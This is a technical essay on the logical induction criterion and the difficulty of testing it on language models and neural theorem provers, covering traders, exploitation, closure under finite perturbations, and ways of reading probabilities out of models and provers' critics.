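# Turning the Logical Induction Criterion into Measurements on Trained Systems

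## The logical induction criterion

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it can state but cannot yet settle. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They defined a criterion that a sequence of probabilities either meets or fails, and proved that some computer program meets it. The criterion treats each probability as a price, and the prices pass if no quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited money from them while risking a limited amount.

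### Doubt about what already follows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone who has not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi would give a probability of about one in ten to the claim that it is a 7. The definition of pi already fixes the digit, so they could settle the question by thinking alone or by running a short program. Uncertainty about a coin that landed out of sight is different, because no amount of thinking reveals how it fell.

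Ordinary probability theory does not allow a reasoner to assign a probability of one in ten to the digit being a 7. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, "1+1=2" implies that it is, and the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation forces the probability down to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this observation back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

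A reasoner needs probabilities before anyone has proved the implication. The obvious repair, imposing the rule only after a proof, leaves open what those earlier probabilities should be.

The classic defence of probability theory, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is an argument about betting. A reasoner whose probabilities break the rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, a bookie can also make a Dutch book against a reasoner by knowing one theorem the reasoner doesn't. At full strength, the argument therefore requires the reasoner to know every logical consequence of everything. Logical induction also uses betting, but it restricts the strategies available to the bookie.

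### Prices, worlds and traders

Sentences are written in a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. The *price* of a sentence $\phi$ is a rational number between 0 and 1, read as the cost in dollars of a share that pays $1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \ldots$, one for each day, where $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ is the price of $\phi$ on day $n$. A price of 10 cents on day 50 means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 10% that day, and the price may change on day 51.

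A *deductive process* runs alongside the market. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \ldots$, where $D_n$ contains the sentences proved by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence in the language. Let $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ be the set of worlds not yet ruled out on day $n$, meaning those that make every sentence in $D_n$ true and respect the rules for "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives. This test is deliberately weak, because a reasoner with limited time cannot tell which worlds contain a deeper contradiction. For example, the connectives alone do not rule out a world in which "1+1=2" is false, so that world survives until the deductive process has done enough to exclude it.

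A *trader* is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day $n$. The strategy consists of a finite list of sentences and, for each sentence, a formula that turns the prices up to and including day $n$ into a number of shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. For example, if the strategy for day 7 is to buy 3 shares of $\phi$ at 40 cents each and sell 2 shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents each, the trader pays a net 60 cents. The trader doesn't need to hold cash beforehand, so the definition of exploitation below has to limit losses.

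The formulas must be continuous in the prices, so a tiny change in price may cause only a tiny change in the order. Sentences like $\chi$, "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents", make this condition necessary. If orders could jump, a trader could buy $\chi$ at any price under 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. One can also read the condition as finite precision, meaning that a sufficiently small shift in the price does not affect the trader's orders.

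The criterion also limits computing time. It considers only traders for which some program can write down the strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, so the time allowed can grow each day, but not exponentially. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, says that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. The 2016 paper notes that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to $n^2$, would give a less capable reasoner that runs faster. One can therefore vary the *trader class*, the set of traders against which one tests a market.

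### Exploitation

How much has a trader made by day $n$? That depends on which sentences are true, and on day $n$ nobody knows all of them, so the definition values the trader's holdings separately in each world. Let $T_i[\phi]$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ bought on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}(\phi)$ be 1 if $\phi$ is true in the world $\mathbb{W}$ and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth on day $n$, judged by $\mathbb{W}$, is

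$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)=\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\phi}T_i[\phi]\,\big(\mathbb{W}(\phi)-\mathbb{P}_i(\phi)\big).$$

Each share contributes what it is worth in that world minus what it cost. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of all such values,

$$\Big\{\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\Big\},$$

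is bounded below but not bounded above. The lower bound means that there is some sum of money which the trader never stands to lose more of, on any day, in any world still open on that day. A cap of this kind on a trader's losses is its *budget*. The definition requires some finite budget and does not care how large.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process does not rule out worlds where the sentence is false until it proves the sentence on day 100. After day 99 the trader has paid \$49.50 for 99 shares, so its net worth is −\$49.50 in worlds where the sentence is false and +\$49.50 in worlds where it is true. From day 100 on, only worlds where the sentence is true remain, and each share is worth a dollar in all of them. The trader's net worth is then 50 cents times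 the number of days elapsed, which comes to \$500 on day 1,000 and \$5,000 on day 10,000. Its possible net worth never falls below −\$49.50 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence and the price stays at 50 cents, the same daily purchase no longer exploits the market. Worlds in which the sentence is false are never ruled out, and in those worlds the trader's loss grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

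A trader can still profit from undecidable sentences by buying them in combination. Suppose neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is provable but "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is, and the market sells $\phi$ at 20 cents and $\psi$ at 30. Ten shares of each cost \$5. Once the deductive process has proved the disjunction, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the twenty shares are worth at least \$10 and the trader is at least \$5 ahead. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit. The trader makes this profit even though neither sentence is ever decided and no share ever pays out.

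### The criterion and the existence theorem

A market meets the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Such a market is a *logical inductor*.

The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that, for any deductive process, some computable market satisfies the criterion and lists only finitely many non-zero prices each day. This is not obvious, because the prices have to withstand every polynomial-time trader at once, including traders that nobody has thought of. The proof constructs such a market by simulating more and more traders and searching each day for prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

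### Four guarantees

The criterion is stated only in terms of money, but it implies many properties that one would want from a careful reasoner. The four that matter most for measurement all assume that the market is a logical inductor over a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, and that its deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that are inconsistent with that theory. The theorems concern sequences of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ that a program can write down in polynomial time, though the sentences may be arbitrarily hard to prove.

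The theorems use a limit sign. For two sequences of numbers,

$$x_n \approx_n y_n \quad\text{means}\quad \lim_{n\to\infty}(x_n-y_n)=0.$$

For any positive tolerance, there is a day after which the two sequences stay within that tolerance of each other. The sign does not specify that day, so a guarantee written with it gives no rate of convergence.

*Provability induction* concerns patterns among theorems. If every $\phi_n$ is a theorem, then

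$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\approx_n 1,$$

and if every $\phi_n$ is refutable, the price tends to 0 instead. The subscripts carry the content, since the theorem checks the $n$th sentence on the $n$th day. Imagine a very slow program that in fact always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs together. For each particular input $n$ the sentence "the output on $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" has a proof, namely running the program, and that proof might not turn up until some day $f(n)$, vastly later than day $n$. A market that priced every sentence at 0 until its proof appeared would be right about each of these sentences eventually and would still violate the theorem. A logical inductor prices them close to a dollar by day $n$, however fast $f$ grows.

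The trader behind this result is simple, at least in the sketch that Garrabrant and colleagues give. If $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ kept dropping below $1-\varepsilon$, the trader would wait for such a day, buy one share, hold it until the proof arrived, pocket at least $\varepsilon$, and start again. It never has more than a dollar at stake, and its profits add up without limit. (The full proof smooths the sharp threshold into a continuous one.)

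Many sequences are neither all true nor all false. The theorem on *learning pseudorandom frequencies* covers sequences whose truth values look like coin tosses to the market. To make "look like" exact, take any rule that gives each day $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, where a polynomial-time program writes the rule as a continuous function of the prices so far. Such a rule picks out a subsequence, with partial membership allowed. Let $\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)$ be 1 if $\phi_i$ is a theorem and 0 otherwise, and suppose the theory decides every $\phi_i$. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if, for every rule of this kind,

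$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}=p.$$

No such rule, in other words, can find a subsequence that is true more often than the rest. Under that condition $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\approx_n p$.

The example again uses digits of pi, this time at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that the digits almost immediately become infeasible to compute. Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7. If these digits are as patternless as they appear, which nobody has proved, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ tends to 10 cents. The price of each individual claim will eventually move from 10 cents to 0 or a dollar, when the digit becomes known.

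*Recurring calibration* runs in the other direction, from the prices to the truth. In everyday terms a forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the things they call 80% likely turn out true. Fix a band of prices from $a$ to $b$, and let $I_i$ be 1 when $\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i)$ lies well inside the band, 0 when it lies outside, and something in between near the edges, so that $I_i$ varies continuously with the price. Suppose the theory decides every $\phi_i$ and the $I_i$ add up to infinity. Then consider the fraction of truths among the sentences priced in the band,

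$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} I_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} I_i}.$$

If this fraction converges as $n$ grows, its limit is between $a$ and $b$. If it doesn't converge, it still has a limit point in that range, meaning a value that it comes within any positive distance of infinitely often.

The second clause is weaker than it may look. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence built in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. All the sentences in a block share one truth value, fixed by whether some remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should assign every sentence a probability of 50%. Yet each completed block makes up about nine-tenths of the sequence so far, so at the end of a block either about 90% or more of the sentences have been true, or about 10% or fewer. The probabilities are right, but the reasoner looks badly calibrated on nearly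 every day that anyone checks. Good calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner whose "80%" claims come true too seldom can assign 80% to a few claims it is sure are true, which brings the average up.

The last guarantee, *no expected net update*, is about the market's prices for claims about its own future prices. Such claims are ordinary mathematics, because a program computes the market and the theory can describe programs. For a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, the market's expected value on day $n$ is

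$$\mathbb{E}_n(X)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}X>i/n\text{”}).$$

If on day 10 the market is certain that $X$ is 0.6, then the six sentences from "$X>0$" to "$X>0.5$" each cost a dollar and the other four cost nothing, and the formula returns 0.6. Now let $f(n)$ be a later day, such as $2n$ or $2^n$; formally, $f(n)>n$ and a program finds $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$ itself. Then

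$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}\big).$$

Today's price matches today's expectation of the later price, though the later price may be very different. For example, a claim about a digit of pi that costs 10 cents today will end up at either 0 or a dollar, and a market that gives the dollar a one in ten chance has an expectation of 10 cents. In the long run, the theorem rules out foreseeable drift, such as when a market prices a series of claims at 30 cents while its own prices imply that they will cost 60 cents next week. Ordinary probability theory requires the same of a reasoner who is waiting for new evidence, and here the requirement also applies when the new information comes from further computation.

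Garrabrant and colleagues derive some of these results from other theorems instead of building a separate trader for each. Calibration is a special case of a stronger theorem about bias, and the "no expected net update" result follows from two other theorems about expectations. All four results are consequences of the criterion, so a market that violated any of them would not be a logical inductor, and by definition some polynomial-time trader would exploit it. A researcher who wants to use that trader as a test has to write it down first.

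### Two kinds of trained system

Trained systems, meaning models whose behaviour depends on learned weights, also produce numbers that look like prices on unproved claims. A language model is a network trained on text, and it may answer "70%" when a user asks how likely a conjecture is. A theorem prover searches for a formal proof step by step, and some provers guide the search with a critic, a learned network that scores how likely an unfinished proof is to be completed. The existence theorem does not apply to either system, since it concerns an algorithm built to satisfy the criterion. Any test of these numbers against the criterion can only be partial, because the criterion covers infinitely many days and every polynomial-time trader, while a trained system produces a finite list of numbers and a tester has time to run only some of the traders.

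## Why no finite record settles the criterion

Whatever prices a market has posted up to today, its later prices determine whether it is a logical inductor. A longer record therefore doesn't improve a partial test of the logical induction criterion. More data usually does improve a partial test, as when ten thousand tosses of a coin tell us more about it than ten do.

### Changing finitely many days

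Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations. If the price lists of two markets, $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ and $\overline{\mathbb{P}'}$, differ on only finitely many days, then either both markets are logical inductors or neither is. For example, if every price in a logical inductor is set to 0 on the 23rd day only, the result is still a logical inductor.

To prove this, suppose that a trader $\overline{T}$ exploits $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ and that $\overline{\mathbb{P}'}$ agrees with $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ from day $N$ on. The same trader may not exploit $\overline{\mathbb{P}'}$, because its orders can depend on old prices. For example, a trader might buy a number of shares of $\phi$ every day equal to the price of $\phi$ on day 1. If that price was 50 cents in one market and 0 in the other, the trader buys half a share a day in the first and nothing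 in the second.

The repair is a new trader $\overline{T}'$ that carries a table of the prices in $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ before day $N$. Wherever the old trader's formula refers to one of those prices, the new trader uses the entry in the table. It therefore places the same orders against $\overline{\mathbb{P}'}$ as the old trader places against $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$, and from day $N$ on it also pays the same prices. For any later day $n$ and any world $\mathbb{W}$, everything from day $N$ on cancels:

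$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)-\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T'_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}'})\Big)=\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i<N}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)-\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i<N}T'_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}'})\Big).$$

The right-hand side involves finitely many trades, so its size stays below some fixed amount in every world. Shifting a trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount cannot change whether it is bounded below or unbounded above, so the new trader exploits $\overline{\mathbb{P}'}$. It still runs in polynomial time because the table never grows. The table is finite if each day's list has finitely many non-zero prices, which is true of any record that someone could write down. Swapping the two markets proves the other direction.

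Any record of prices for days 1 to $N$, good or bad, can be continued from day $N+1$ with the prices of the logical inductor that the existence theorem provides. The combined market differs from that inductor on at most $N$ days, so it meets the criterion.

The same record also has a continuation that fails the criterion, in which the price list of day $N$ repeats forever. The list has finitely many non-zero entries and there are infinitely many theorems, so some theorem has a price of 0. A trader that buys one share of this theorem every day from day $N$ onward pays nothing, so its net worth cannot fall below zero in any world. Once the deductive process proves the theorem, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader's net worth grows by a dollar a day without limit.

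This argument applies to records of prices, but someone who knows the program that produces them may be able to tell whether it meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm does, which they could not have established by watching its prices. Knowing the program can also show that a market fails. Suppose a program assigns each sentence a price and never revises it. In a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, the price of every theorem tends to 1 and the price of every other sentence tends to something below 1. A price that never changes is its own limit, so to meet the criterion the program would have to price theorems, and only theorems, at exactly 1. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by looking up its price, but by a classical result no program can decide this.

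Every market with permanently fixed prices therefore fails the criterion, however good the prices are. A language model with frozen weights that always returns the same number for the same sentence is such a market if that number counts as its price on every day. Its failure follows from the fixed prices alone, so it is no evidence about how well the model handles logical uncertainty.

### Winnings and deadlines

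A trader's winnings to date don't show whether it exploits the market either. The trader that bought a share of "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents was \$5,000 ahead on day 10,000. If the market raises the price to a dollar the next day and leaves it there, later purchases gain nothing and the trader stays \$5,000 ahead. Its net worth is bounded above, so it does not exploit the market. The same would be true if its winnings had stopped at \$5 billion. Early losses don't rule out exploitation, because a trader can be a million dollars down on day 10,000 and exploit the market afterwards, as long as its net worth is bounded below. The market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does have an explicit limit on what a trader with a given budget can win, but the criterion doesn't require one.

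The guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't set a deadline by which a logical inductor must give a theorem a high price. A low price on any particular day is therefore not enough to show that a system fails the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that convergence may take a very long time.

They also do not give a running time for their own algorithm, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers. For logical inductors in general, they expect a trade-off between the time it takes to compute the prices for day $n$ and the number of days the prices take to converge. They leave the steepness of this trade-off as an open problem. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe logical inductors as having "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds".

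The second half of that phrase refers to the following theorem. Let $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ be a deadline in the tester's sense, meaning that if $\phi$ is a theorem, its price is above $1-\varepsilon$ on every day after $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$. If the market is a logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs, such as Peano arithmetic, no program computes $f$.

The proof runs two searches at once. Given a sentence $\phi$, one search goes through all proofs, looking for a proof of $\phi$. The other goes through the market's prices, looking for a missed deadline, meaning a day $n$ and a whole number $b$ with

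$$n>f\big(\phi,\tfrac1b\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_n(\phi)\le 1-\tfrac1b.$$

If $\phi$ is a theorem, it has no missed deadlines, and the search for a proof succeeds. If $\phi$ is not a theorem, its price has a limit below 1, so for large enough $b$ every sufficiently late day is a missed deadline, and the search through the prices succeeds. If a program could compute $f$, the two searches together would decide, for any given sentence, whether it is provable, which is again impossible.

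This rules out a computable deadline that works for all sentences. One could still exist for a narrower class, such as claims about particular digits of pi, where a program can settle every case. A particular algorithm might have a deadline for those claims, but the criterion doesn't guarantee one. Because the criterion is closed under finite perturbations, a logical inductor still satisfies it if its prices are replaced with bad ones until after any given deadline. A missed deadline can therefore refute a claim about one algorithm, but it cannot show that a market violates the criterion.

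Benchmarks have a further difficulty because they consist of particular claims that somebody chose. Garrabrant and colleagues list as an open problem how to direct a logical inductor's computing time towards one sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Their algorithm has no obvious way to do this, so even a true logical inductor might have used very little computing time on the claims in a given benchmark.

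### A trader with the answers built in

The choice of traders raises a separate problem, because "polynomial time" has no content once the number of days is fixed. A trader runs in polynomial time if there are constants $c$ and $k$, of any size, such that its program writes the strategy for day $n$ in at most $c\,n^k$ steps. Over a thousand days, any program that finishes its work each day can meet this condition if it stops trading after day 1,000. We can then set $k$ to 1 and $c$ to the largest number of steps the program ever used.

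One such program holds a list of the answers. Suppose a benchmark has $m$ claims with truth values $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_m$, each 1 or 0, and a system prices them at $p_1,\ldots,p_m$. The trader looks up each claim, buys one share if it is true and sells one if it is false. It earns $1-p_i$ on a true claim and $p_i$ on a false one, for a total of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\theta_i-p_i|.$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims that some very distant digit of pi is a 7 are true, and that a market prices each claim at 10 cents. A trader that buys the true claims and sells the false ones makes 90 cents on each of the 100 true claims and 10 cents on each of the 900 false ones, \$180 in all. If the digits are as patternless as they seem, a logical inductor would also settle on 10 cents while it waits for the answers. To hold this trader to zero profit, the market would have to price every true claim at a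 dollar and every false one at nothing, which would require having no logical uncertainty left.

No trader limited to one share per claim can do better than this one, so the sum above is also the largest profit over all such traders. Divided by $m$, it is the average distance between the prices and the truth, which a tester could compute from the answer key without using traders. If order size has no limit, profit has no maximum and doesn't give even this average. For example, a trader that buys and sells a thousand shares at a time makes \$180,000 in the same market.

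Answer tables are harmless in the limit because a program has finite length, so its table covers finitely many claims and can win only a finite amount. Garrabrant and colleagues use such tables freely in their proofs. One example is the trader with the list of old prices. Another is a program that contains the number of a day after which certain prices have settled, a constant that can be "hard-coded at a fixed cost". The theory can ignore the effect of this hard-coding because it covers infinitely many days, but in a finite test the table may cover every claim.

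To exclude the table, a tester has to set an explicit numerical limit on the length of a trader's program. A table of $m$ answers with no pattern in them takes about $m$ bits, so a limit far below $m$ keeps it out. The tester also needs an explicit limit on running time, because some short programs win everything the table wins if they have enough time. A few lines of code compute the digits of pi, and another short program goes through all possible proofs until it has settled each claim, provided the claims are decidable. The two limits together leave a finite set of traders, and the largest profit among them can measure something other than the average error. How informative that profit is depends on the number of claims, because the tester needs more claims to discount luck when there are more traders.

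Even the numbering of the days is a choice. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, a short follow-up paper, calls the use of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and sketches a proof that thinning out the days changes the trader class. Suppose we keep a logical inductor's prices only for days of the form $2^{2^n}$ (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), thin out the deductive process in the same way, and renumber the remaining days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The result is a logical inductor even against traders that run in exponential time, which may use up to $c\cdot 2^{n^c}$ steps on the new day $n$.

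Day $n$ of the thinned market is day $2^{2^n}$ of the original, and some polynomial in $2^{2^n}$ far exceeds the exponential time bound $c\cdot 2^{n^c}$. So if an exponential-time trader exploited the thinned market, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by making the same trades on the same days and doing nothing on the days in between. The converse doesn't hold, since a market can satisfy the criterion on the sparse days while its prices on all the other days never converge.

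A record from a trained system has no day numbers until somebody assigns them. The same four price lists could be assigned to days 1 to 4 or to days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and nothing in the lists favours either choice. Garrabrant and colleagues also regard checking the $n$th sentence on the $n$th day as a fairly arbitrary choice. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems $\phi_n$, it can also write out $\phi_{n^2}$, so a logical inductor's price for $\phi_{n^2}$ on day $n$ must also approach 1 as $n$ grows. The same guarantee therefore supports testing either the 100th sentence or the 10,000th on day 100.

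### Other quantities defined in the limit

Scientists routinely study concepts defined by a limit, so this argument would have to be wrong if it ruled out empirical work on all of them. For example, changing finitely many coin tosses never changes the limiting frequency of heads, so closure under finite perturbations holds for coins too. A coin whose frequency of heads tends to one half could land heads on each of its first 10,000 tosses, but nobody who saw that would still call the coin fair.

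Statisticians test the stronger hypothesis that the tosses are independent and each has a probability of one half of landing heads. Under this hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the share of heads in $n$ tosses misses one half by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 tosses and $\varepsilon=0.02$, this bound is about 0.0007, so 5,200 heads would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. That count would still not settle the limiting frequency. People accept this because the physics of tossing gives them good reason to treat the tosses as independent, and under independence the early tosses are informative about the later ones.

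Algorithmic complexity is a closer parallel. The complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and Garrabrant and colleagues use a version of it to bound how far the limiting price of an undecidable sentence stays from 0 and 1. Changing the programming language changes every string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters over infinitely many strings. But that amount can determine the complexity of a single string because, as with the answer table, one can always invent a language in which a one-character command prints exactly that string. No program computes the complexity of every string, either.

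Researchers can still do useful empirical work with a compressor, a program that shortens files reversibly, if they choose it before seeing the data. There are $2^m$ files of $m$ bits, and fewer than $2^{m-k+1}$ possible compressed versions of at most $m-k$ bits. Since different files need different compressed versions, fewer than one in $2^{k-1}$ of the files can shrink by $k$ bits or more. If a file shrinks by 20 bits, either something other than fair coin tosses produced it or an event with a probability below one in 500,000 occurred. The test doesn't require knowing the file's true complexity.

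Garrabrant and colleagues similarly compare their theory to Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and which no program can run. Practical methods that combine the forecasts of many experts follow the same basic plan and often predict well. They suggest trying the equivalent for logic by choosing a limited domain and a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time, and then using standard approximation methods such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. In 2016 they wrote that whether such an algorithm would learn to respect logical patterns was an untested empirical question. A good result would show that the algorithm is useful, which doesn't require meeting the criterion, but the experiment wouldn't show whether the algorithm meets it.

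The reply is therefore right that a definition by limits does not prevent measurement, but in each of these cases the measurement tests an added hypothesis with specific numbers. For a language model, such a hypothesis might concern 10,000 claims and 500 traders fixed in advance, with each trader limited to a program of 2,000 bits and a million steps of computing time per claim. It could state that no trader, buying or selling at most one share of each claim, ends more than \$200 ahead. A single trader that finishes \$300 ahead would refute it. The criterion neither implies this hypothesis nor follows from it, since a logical inductor can have terrible prices for the first 10,000 claims, and a market that fails the criterion can have excellent ones.

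Could good early prices at least make it more likely that the later ones are good? They could, if the tester knew something about the system that connects the two, as the physics of tossing does for coins. For mathematical claims the connection is harder to come by. In the sequence built from blocks of sentences with a shared truth value, a thousand correct prices in a row may amount to one lucky guess. Garrabrant and colleagues do have a theorem for better-behaved cases. It concerns the average amount by which the prices exceed the truth,

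$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i)-\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)\big)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i},$$

where the weights $w_i$ pick out the days to be counted. If those days are far enough apart that a program can settle each chosen sentence before the next one comes up, this average tends to 0 for a logical inductor. That is a reason to prefer benchmarks in which the answers arrive between predictions. The theorem gives no rate, so the tester still has to decide how small the average should be after 10,000 claims, and to justify the figure.

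The tester also has to justify the choice of traders. People who rely on the model's probabilities might act on the same patterns as the traders, or the traders might check relations between claims that any competent mathematician would respect. Either could be a reason to care whether the model withstands those 500 traders, and neither reason depends on a theorem about the limit.

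## What counts as a price, a day and a proof in a trained system

The logical induction criterion applies to a sequence of price lists and a deductive process. A trained system comes with neither, so a tester has to build both from what the system produces. Let $p(\phi;\,c,b,e)$ be the number that the tester obtains for the sentence $\phi$ from checkpoint $c$, a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Here $b$ is the amount of computing the system may use, and $e$ is the *elicitation*, the procedure that reads a probability out of the system. Picking a checkpoint and an amount of computing for each day gives a market:

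$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)=p(\phi;\,c_n,b_n,e).$$

The tester must also say which sentences count as proved on day $n$. Some of these choices make every system fail, and others leave the traders no way to profit.

### Reading a price from a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a prompt states a claim and asks whether it is true or false, the tester can take the probabilities $q$ of the two answers and rescale them to add up to 1:

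$$p=\frac{q(\text{true})}{q(\text{true})+q(\text{false})}.$$

Measuring this *answer-token probability* takes only one run of the model. But it is the probability that a particular word comes next, and a model may spread its probability over "true", "yes" and "correct". *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) avoids the corresponding scores for proof steps in its theorem prover because they penalise any step with several equivalent wordings.

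Reasoning before the answer causes another difficulty. Suppose the model writes out an argument $r$ first. By the end the argument has usually reached a conclusion, so the probability of "true" is close to 0 or 1, even if another run would have concluded the opposite. The probability before the model has written anything is an average over all the arguments it might write,

$$P(\text{true})=\sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{true}\mid r).$$

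Nobody can compute this sum in full, but a tester can estimate it by running the model many times and counting how often it answers "true".

With 100 runs and an underlying frequency of 10%, the count has a standard error of 3 percentage points. More runs reduce this error, but the frequency of an answer may still differ from the model's confidence in it. Take the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7. A model that always gives its best guess answers "false" every time, so the frequency of "true" is 0, although 10% would be the right price. The sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token, has a similar effect. At temperature $T$ a two-way answer with probability $p$ comes up with probability

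$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}},$$

so at a temperature of 0.5 an answer with probability 10% appears only about 1.2% of the time.

A tester can instead ask the model to write down a probability. This avoids the problem with best guesses, because a model can state 10% for the digit and still answer "false" whenever someone asks for a verdict. The tester can also ask about any event they can describe. However, the stated number is generated text, so it may vary from run to run. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) deals with this by averaging five stated scores, sampled at a temperature of 0.3.

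The same weights can therefore give a stated 10%, an answer-token probability of 4% and a frequency of 0 for one claim, and the theory doesn't define which of these is the price. I would count them as three different markets, and rewording the prompt may produce a fourth. A stated number seems the best default for claims that nobody can settle quickly, because it doesn't confuse confidence with a best guess. The tester has to keep the prompt, temperature, random seed and number of runs fixed with any of these methods, so that traders face a definite price.

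The wording of the event matters as much as the method. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to find a complete proof or counterexample for each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate for the 87 conjectures that survived an audit was 0.617, and it resolved 9 of them. Because either a proof or a counterexample counted as success, the estimate should be high for a conjecture the model was sure it could refute and low for one that looked certainly true but hopeless to prove.

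### What provers train their critics to predict

A theorem prover's critic often returns a score between 0 and 1, which also looks like a price. Many current provers write their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks each proof. The prover applies *tactics*, commands that each replace the current goal with zero or more new goals, and it has a proof once no goals remain. The critic's scores determine which goals the prover searches more.

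*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes an early critic whose output comes close to a probability. The output is the probability the critic gives to the word "provable" when the only alternative is "unprovable". The training target is 1 for a goal that the search solved, 0 for a goal on which every tactic the prover tried failed or led to a dead end, and the search's own running estimate for other goals it visited often. A true goal can therefore get a target of 0 because the prover tried no tactic that worked. When a tactic produces several goals, the search multiplies their scores, treating them as independent for simplicity. Two goals with scores of 0.5 get 0.25 together, even if both depend on the same missing lemma and the chance of solving both is really 0.5.

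Several later critics estimate a distance instead. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a prover built at Google DeepMind. Its critic predicts a value $V$, which is minus the number of tactics on the longest branch of the remaining proof. The training data contain successful proofs and disproofs only, because the system filters out failed attempts. The critic therefore never trains on a goal for which the search found nothing, and it returns a finite number of steps even for a goal that has no proof. To compare tactics, the search turns the value into

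$$Q=\gamma^{-V-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a goal 11 tactics from completion would score $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. That number is a discounted distance, and it doesn't mean that anything has a 35% chance of happening.

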